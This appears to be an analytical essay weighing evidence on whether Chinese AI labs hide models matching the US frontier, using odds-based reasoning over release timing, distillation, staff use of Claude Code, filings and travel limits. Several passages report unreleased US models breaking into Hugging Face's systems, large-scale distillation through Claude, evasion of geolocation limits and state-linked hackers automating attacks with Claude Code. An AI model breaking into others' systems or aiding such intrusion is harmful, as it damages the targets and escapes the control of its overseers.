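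Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after three incidents it disclosed in July, Axios reports, and had resumed most of it by 1 September. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, but they probably delayed the company by less than that, since neither stopped all of its research.

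Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said he wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

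The postponement may delay Anthropic by less than six weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably come forward if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Even a six-week delay would affect only models due in 2027, and OpenAI or Google could reach the next level first. If neither did, and Chinese labs kept their present pace, a seven-month lag would shrink to about five and a half months.

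### How outsiders learned of the unreleased models

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview secret for 30 days after giving it to staff. On 26 March, outsiders found a draft blog post about the model that the company had left publicly accessible. DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026) recounts the leak, citing Fortune. Twelve days after the leak, Anthropic announced the model and published a 244-page description of its abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling.

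OpenAI disclosed its long-running model and Astra in its own posts. Accidents exposed other models. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and a company can't easily hide a model that has broken into someone else's systems. Published proofs revealed the research models, although a proof shows only that a model can do mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses first and withheld their methods from the public.

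Secrets are also harder to keep because so many people know them. Mills had more than two dozen sources. Delaney and colleagues explain that laws in California and New York require frontier developers to report, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'.

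Of the models in these cases, o1 stayed secret the longest. Rumours about a project called Q* circulated in November 2023, but outsiders could not test the model until September 2024. The public seems to hear of a strong model within a month or two once many employees use it, but a small research team can hide the details for most of a year. These cases leave out any model that outsiders never heard about, so secrets probably last longer than the cases suggest.

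## What evidence would reveal stronger unreleased Chinese models?

The clearest evidence would be a scientific or cyber result that no released Chinese model can match, or proof that a lab had finished a model most of a year before releasing it. Neither had become public by December 2026. Most signs suggest that Chinese labs are behind. Over the summer they were still copying American models on a large scale, many engineers in China preferred American coding tools, and at least three of the autumn's leading Chinese models were apparently less than two months old when they were released. But several of these signs overlap, and they do not rule out a small secret project.

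### How much should a sign count?

Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. The two explanations here are parity with hiding, in which a Chinese lab already has a model equal to the best internal US model and keeps it from outsiders, and a real lag, in which even the best internal Chinese models are months behind. For example, a government that stops its AI researchers from travelling abroad may be guarding a secret breakthrough, but a government whose labs were behind might do the same to stop American companies from hiring its best people. If the ban is equally likely under both explanations, it isn't evidence for either.

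The calculation is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign under parity ÷ chance of the sign under a lag)

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that Chinese labs match the US frontier and are hiding it. Evidence that is three times as likely if the labs really lag lowers the odds to 1 to 12, or about 8%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength lowers them to 1 to 36, or about 3%.

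The second step works only if the two signs are independent. Suppose the first sign is that a lab's founder told investors at a meeting that the lab was behind, and the second is a newspaper article about that meeting. Once we know what the founder said, the article is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds stay at 1 to 12. Counting it as a separate sign would give 3% instead of 8%. If the signs overlap only in part, and the second is one and a half times as likely under a lag as under withholding once we know the first, the odds become 1 to 18, or about 5%.

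The absence of leaks can also be evidence that Chinese labs are behind, but its strength depends on how likely a hidden model would be to leak. If the labs were hiding a model that matched the US frontier, and it had a 60% chance of leaking within a year, there would be a 40% chance of seeing no leak in that time. If they were really behind, there would be no such model to leak, so the absence of a leak would be certain, making it 2.5 times as likely as if they were hiding one. If strict security cut the chance of a leak to 20%, that ratio would fall to 1.25.

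Parity with the US frontier is an extreme case. A lab may instead have an internal model that is a month or two ahead of its public one, as is normal before a launch, and most signs are too coarse to detect a gap that small.

### How old are the models when they come out?

If a Chinese lab had matched the US frontier and was hiding it, it would have to hold its models for about eight months before releasing them, because Chinese releases trail US releases by about six months and US labs hold their own models for about two. If the lab were really behind, the wait should be no longer than testing and approval require.

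If a technical report doesn't say when training ended, the model's knowledge cut-off, the date of the latest material in its training data, gives the earliest possible date. The lab can't have held the finished model for longer than the time from cut-off to release. The actual wait is usually much shorter, because preparing the data and training on it also take months. A model released in December with a February cut-off may have been ready in March, or it may have been in training until November. An old cut-off is therefore weak evidence of withholding. A recent cut-off is better evidence against it, although a lab can make an old model look newer by adding recent documents in a short final stage of training.

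Evidence of distillation can date a model more precisely. The models DeepSeek and Moonshot had released by late October were reportedly trained on answers from GPT-6 Astra, which dates from early September. If that is right, each lab held its model back for less than two months. Alibaba said Qwen4 was still in training on 22 September, which sets a similar limit for Qwen4-Max.

DeepSeek has even released models before finishing them. It offered V4 as a preview in April and kept improving it. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reported that the official version of V4-Flash, released on 31 July, scored far higher on agent tasks than the V4-Pro preview. DeepSeek had not yet released the official V4-Pro. Since it lets customers use unfinished models, it is probably not withholding finished ones for eight months.

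These dates make it unlikely that the big labs routinely finish models and then delay releasing them. They are much weaker evidence against the existence of a model that a lab never intends to release, since the lab could keep it secret and still release weaker, newer models on time.

### Did better models appear when rules eased?

If a state order were holding back strong models, relaxing the order should produce a sudden leap in the capability of released models, probably at several labs at once. If the labs are actually behind, their next models should continue the existing trend.

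The best test so far came at the end of August 2023, when Baidu was first allowed to open Ernie Bot to the general public. If the approval process had been delaying the release of Chinese models as good as GPT-4, they should have appeared that autumn. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration under the new export rules in October 2026, which removed some uncertainty about foreign sales. The releases that followed showed no leap in capability. UK AISI judged that Kimi K3.1 Pro had left the gap in hacking ability roughly unchanged, and MiniMax conceded that M4 trailed the leading closed models. This is weak evidence against the labs having withheld stronger models, because Beijing had not banned releases before the registration.

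A burst of releases can have causes other than labs releasing models they had withheld. Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, and Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released upgraded models over the following weeks. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, explains that the Lunar New Year holiday has become a showcase for Chinese AI. A strong new American model could also lead to a burst of releases a month or two later, once several Chinese labs had distilled it. A large jump by one lab can come from further training of an existing model, which is how Z.ai explains GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability.

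### Continued reliance on American models

A lab with a secret model at the frontier would have much less reason to copy American ones. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of relaying their customers' requests through Claude to collect the answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for more than 151 million of them between May and July, Moonshot for about 23 million, and DeepSeek for more than 12.1 million within 14 days in July.

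The labs were mostly copying models below the top of Anthropic's range. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the misuse it found involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and that only one distillation case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class. A lab whose own model matched Fable 5 would gain little from distilling Opus.

They also took risks at home. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether the two companies had passed sensitive user data to Claude. Stan reports that the regulator summoned all seven labs and had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

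This sign deserves only limited weight. The figures come from a competitor of the accused labs. A small team might also have a secret model that it doesn't share with the people who build the public products. And a lab short of chips might prefer Claude's answers even if it had an equally good model, because generating them uses Anthropic's computers instead of its own. Distillation on this scale is perhaps twice as likely if the labs are really behind as if they are hiding models that match the US frontier.

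### Claude Code and Alibaba's ban

Staff at Chinese technology companies also used American models for their own work, although Anthropic doesn't allow its services in China. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was especially popular. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and said none of them used Chinese coding tools. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers and academics said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

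According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, Ant gave its staff corporate Claude accounts through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance let engineers expense personal subscriptions, though it didn't provide access itself, five employees said. ByteDance's willingness to pay for an American model is relevant because it is one of the two companies most able to afford a secret frontier model of its own.

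Alibaba, the other, banned Claude Code in July after users discovered that it contained hidden code for identifying people in China or linked to Chinese labs. Anthropic had added the code in March to combat distillation and promised to remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Alibaba put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software and told employees to uninstall all Anthropic models and agent products by 10 July. An insider confirmed to Caixin that employees were to use the company's own assistant, Qoder, instead, according to *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026).

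The ban is weak evidence that Alibaba no longer needed Claude, since it is about as likely whether the company is behind the US frontier or withholding its best models. The hidden code gave Alibaba sufficient reason to act in either case, and the dispute over distillation may have given it another. The Standard's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropics coding tool source says* notes that Anthropic had accused Alibaba the month before of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. The ban also suggests that employees had been using Claude Code, and that use is more informative than the ban itself.

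Market figures are a poor guide to which tools engineers use. The research firm IDC credits Qoder with 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools, but ChinAI suspects that this figure reflects what companies have officially adopted, while individual employees use Claude Code. A Chinese forum commenter translated by ChinAI wrote that programmers at the big companies rarely used their employers' own tools. The same commenter predicted that every major Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code within days, which didn't happen. China's National Vulnerability Database advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one, so the authorities weren't insisting that people stop using Claude Code.

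Staff use is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most engineers at Alibaba or ByteDance don't build frontier models and wouldn't have access to a secret one. Many may also like Claude Code's software, apart from the model behind it. Staff use also overlaps heavily with distillation as evidence, since both follow from American models being better than anything else these people could use.

### Scientific and cyber results

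Unreleased American models became known partly through what they did, including mathematical proofs and the Hugging Face hack. A hidden Chinese model should become known the same way, through results that no released Chinese model could reproduce. Outsiders could test whether a result meets that standard by giving the released Chinese models the same problem, with plenty of time and tools.

Research results that seem beyond public models are imperfect evidence of a stronger unreleased model. Skilled people working with a public model may achieve more than the model can alone, and a result may come from a narrow system built for one task, which is weak evidence of general ability. A lab may also conceal a model's ability by presenting a computer's proof as human work.

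MiniMax's attacks on encryption schemes are the best Chinese example of such evidence. They came from an internal model that was probably an early or unrestricted version of M4, so they are evidence of a short delay before release and some withheld hacking skills. They don't suggest that MiniMax had matched the US frontier.

No Chinese lab is known to have announced anything comparable to the American proofs of autumn 2026. A lab that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would have had a strong reason to publish a proof before Anthropic did, and could have done so without describing the model. But the American results were only weeks old by December, and a Chinese lab under a secrecy order might have withheld even a proof that important.

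In cyber, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reported on 9 July that firms close to the Chinese state had called on domestic labs to develop their own "Mythos-class" models. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, these firms evidently didn't know of a Chinese equivalent. The report also says that Z.ai had already released products with similar capabilities, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The state could have kept a stronger model secret from its own contractors, so the firms' call is only slight evidence of a real lag.

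### Chips and electricity

In principle, outsiders could look for a hidden model by estimating how much computing a company's chips can do in a year and subtracting what its released models, experiments and customers require. A large remainder might have gone to a secret training run.

The method works better for a small lab than for a large one. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100 chips in May 2026, or 7.3 million chip-days a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 2.9 million chip-days, or 40% of that total, and would be hard to overlook. If a larger company had 200,000 such chips, the same run would use only 4%. Outsiders' estimates of how many chips a Chinese company has, and how heavily it uses them, are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

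Electricity use is no easier to interpret. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the 29,000 chips needed to finish the run in 100 days would draw about 40 megawatts. Matching Grok 4's training in the same time would take 145,000 chips and about 200 megawatts. Satellite images would reveal a site of that size, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a secret model or answering customers' questions.

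Some of the chips Chinese companies use are outside China. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Chinese companies trained models in South-East Asian data centres and served their overseas customers from the same region. They were also expanding their access to data centres in the Middle East. Figures for chips or electricity in China wouldn't include this work. But running a secret project in a foreign data centre is risky, because the owner can see how much computing power the customer uses.

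As of December 2026, no public estimate was accurate enough to show or rule out a remainder, so this sign doesn't yet favour either explanation.

### What companies tell investors

Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where the law requires companies to disclose information that would move their share price. News of a model as good as the best American ones would move it. If the companies are behind, their filings should describe the models they sell and warn about stronger competitors, whereas a company withholding such a model might report spending that its released models can't account for.

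Their silence about a secret model is weak evidence that none exists, however, because Hong Kong's rules let a company keep trade secrets confidential. The accounts are more useful because they show what a company could have afforded. MiniMax's listing prospectus reported about $189 million in research and development spending for 2024. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost up to $220 million at the rental prices of late November 2026, so MiniMax couldn't have hidden one in 2024. Its budget has grown since then, so later accounts would be a better test.

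The same method fails for Alibaba because it spends so much that a run of this cost wouldn't be noticeable in the total. ByteDance isn't listed and publishes much less.

DeepSeek isn't listed either, but *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that it was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from Tencent. Investors on this scale would normally want to know about a company's best unreleased work. But Tencent develops its own models, and DeepSeek might not want to show a secret one to a competitor. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was well behind, which is stronger evidence than anything in the listed companies' accounts.

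### What staff say, and the limits on their travel

People who work on a model are the most likely source of a leak. Former employees are freer to talk than current ones, especially if they have moved abroad. If a Chinese lab had matched the US frontier months ago, some of them would probably have hinted at it by now.

The insider accounts that have come out are evidence against stronger unreleased models. DeepSeek researchers reportedly judged in October that they were three to six months behind the top US models. This estimate and Liang's statement to investors both come from DeepSeek, so they aren't independent, and they don't show what Alibaba or ByteDance has. They are still fairly good evidence, since people at the company have more information than outside testers.

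Beijing has made such accounts less likely by restricting travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had long imposed similar limits on senior staff of state companies and on researchers in sensitive fields.

In September, China extended the limits to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (黃, 2026). The measures are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted employee's family. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, the authorities can also stop a citizen who breaks technology export rules from leaving China if they decide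 that the breach endangers industrial or technological security, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (ABC News, 2026).

These limits are not a sign of hidden models, because they would make just as much sense if China had no secret frontier model to protect. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes them as a way to protect trade secrets in the competition with the United States, and a lab that is six months behind still has trade secrets and people worth hiring. Beijing had also just seen in the Manus affair how easily a company could move its staff and technology abroad.

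The limits do affect how much we can infer from the absence of leaks. If they cut the yearly chance of a leak from 60% to 30%, a year without leaks would be about 1.4 times as likely under a real lag as under withholding, down from 2.5 times. The actual reduction may be smaller, because a source doesn't have to leave China to talk to a journalist. Reuters and Bloomberg both found people inside the country who were willing to discuss the government's confidential plans.

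### Could the state or the military have a secret model?

The hidden model might also belong to the government. The state could train a company's best model further on classified data or build its own frontier model from scratch.

The first option is much easier. Remler points out that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations to assist intelligence work, and that the 2023 rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. China's policy of military–civil fusion is meant to make commercial advances available to the armed forces. Remler concludes that no Chinese company can refuse when the Communist Party asks, although practical friction slows military adoption. A government with such powers has little need to duplicate the companies' work. An adapted model would still have roughly the same general ability as the company's original.

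The Chinese military's purchases and research fit this picture. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In October 2025, Reuters found that a dozen of the army's procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Units that seek public models probably have nothing better. But a secret programme would not advertise for suppliers, and researchers who publish papers are unlikely to have access to it. The notices also predate the models of 2026.

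The hackers' choice of tools is more revealing. After Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025, Chang and Hsiao reported in *Chinese government-backed hackers use AI tool Claude for cyberattacks* that a group the company linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code to automate large-scale attacks. Using an American service let an American company watch the group's operations and shut them down. The group is unlikely to have taken that risk if it had an equally good Chinese model. But it may have been a contractor without access to the state's best tools, and the case is now more than a year old.

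Building a separate frontier model would require a large share of China's scarce chips and many of its best researchers, and people would notice if those researchers left the public labs. A secret project would therefore most plausibly be a joint one with Alibaba or ByteDance. The Pentagon has placed Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist*). The listing reflects the Pentagon's view of Alibaba's links to the Chinese military, but it isn't evidence that Alibaba has built the military a secret model.

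US agencies appear to have published no assessment of hidden Chinese capability. By June 2026, Remler counted only three Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models, all published weeks or months after the models were released. The department's later tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also covered released models. The intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment, which Just Security quotes, concluded that China aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power "by 2030", but this describes China's ambition rather than its progress. In September 2026, US security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese labs' strategy, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed the labs had secretly caught up.

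Officials with evidence of a hidden model might conceal it to protect a source, or reveal it to win support for tighter chip controls. Their public silence is therefore only slightly more likely if Chinese labs are behind than if they are withholding stronger models.

### The signs by December 2026

In the table, a weak sign is up to 1.5 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, and a moderate sign is 1.5 to 3 times as likely. These ratings are judgements. No sign deserves more than a moderate rating, mainly because a small, well-guarded project could have escaped notice.

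| Sign | Public record | Points to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from training to release | less than two months for Qwen4-Max and for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's October models | real lag | moderate |
| Leaps when rules ease | none in autumn 2023 or autumn 2026 | real lag | weak |
| Distillation of US models | about 190 million exchanges with Claude | real lag | moderate |
| Staff use of Claude Code | common, with help from some employers | real lag | weak, overlaps with distillation |
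| Alibaba's ban on Claude Code | hidden tracking code explains it | neither | none |
| Results beyond released models | MiniMax's attacks on encryption | brief withholding | weak |
| Absence of major proofs | no known Chinese equivalent of the US results | real lag | weak |
| Chip and power use | no sufficiently accurate estimates | neither | none |
| Company filings | budgets too small for a large secret run, at least at MiniMax in 2024 | real lag | weak |
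| Insider accounts | DeepSeek's founder and researchers say it is behind | real lag | moderate |
| Travel limits | tighter since May 2026 | neither | none |
| Military purchases and hackers' tools | public Chinese models, Llama and Claude Code | real lag | weak |
| US official assessments | no public claim of a hidden frontier model | real lag | weak |

Outsiders cannot see the evidence that could settle the matter. Each lab has dated test scores for its internal models and records of which projects used its chips. The government has its classified military contracts and any secrecy orders it has issued. Alibaba's and ByteDance's records would be the most useful, because those two companies could best afford a secret training run and no insider at either is known to have said how its best internal model compares with the American ones.
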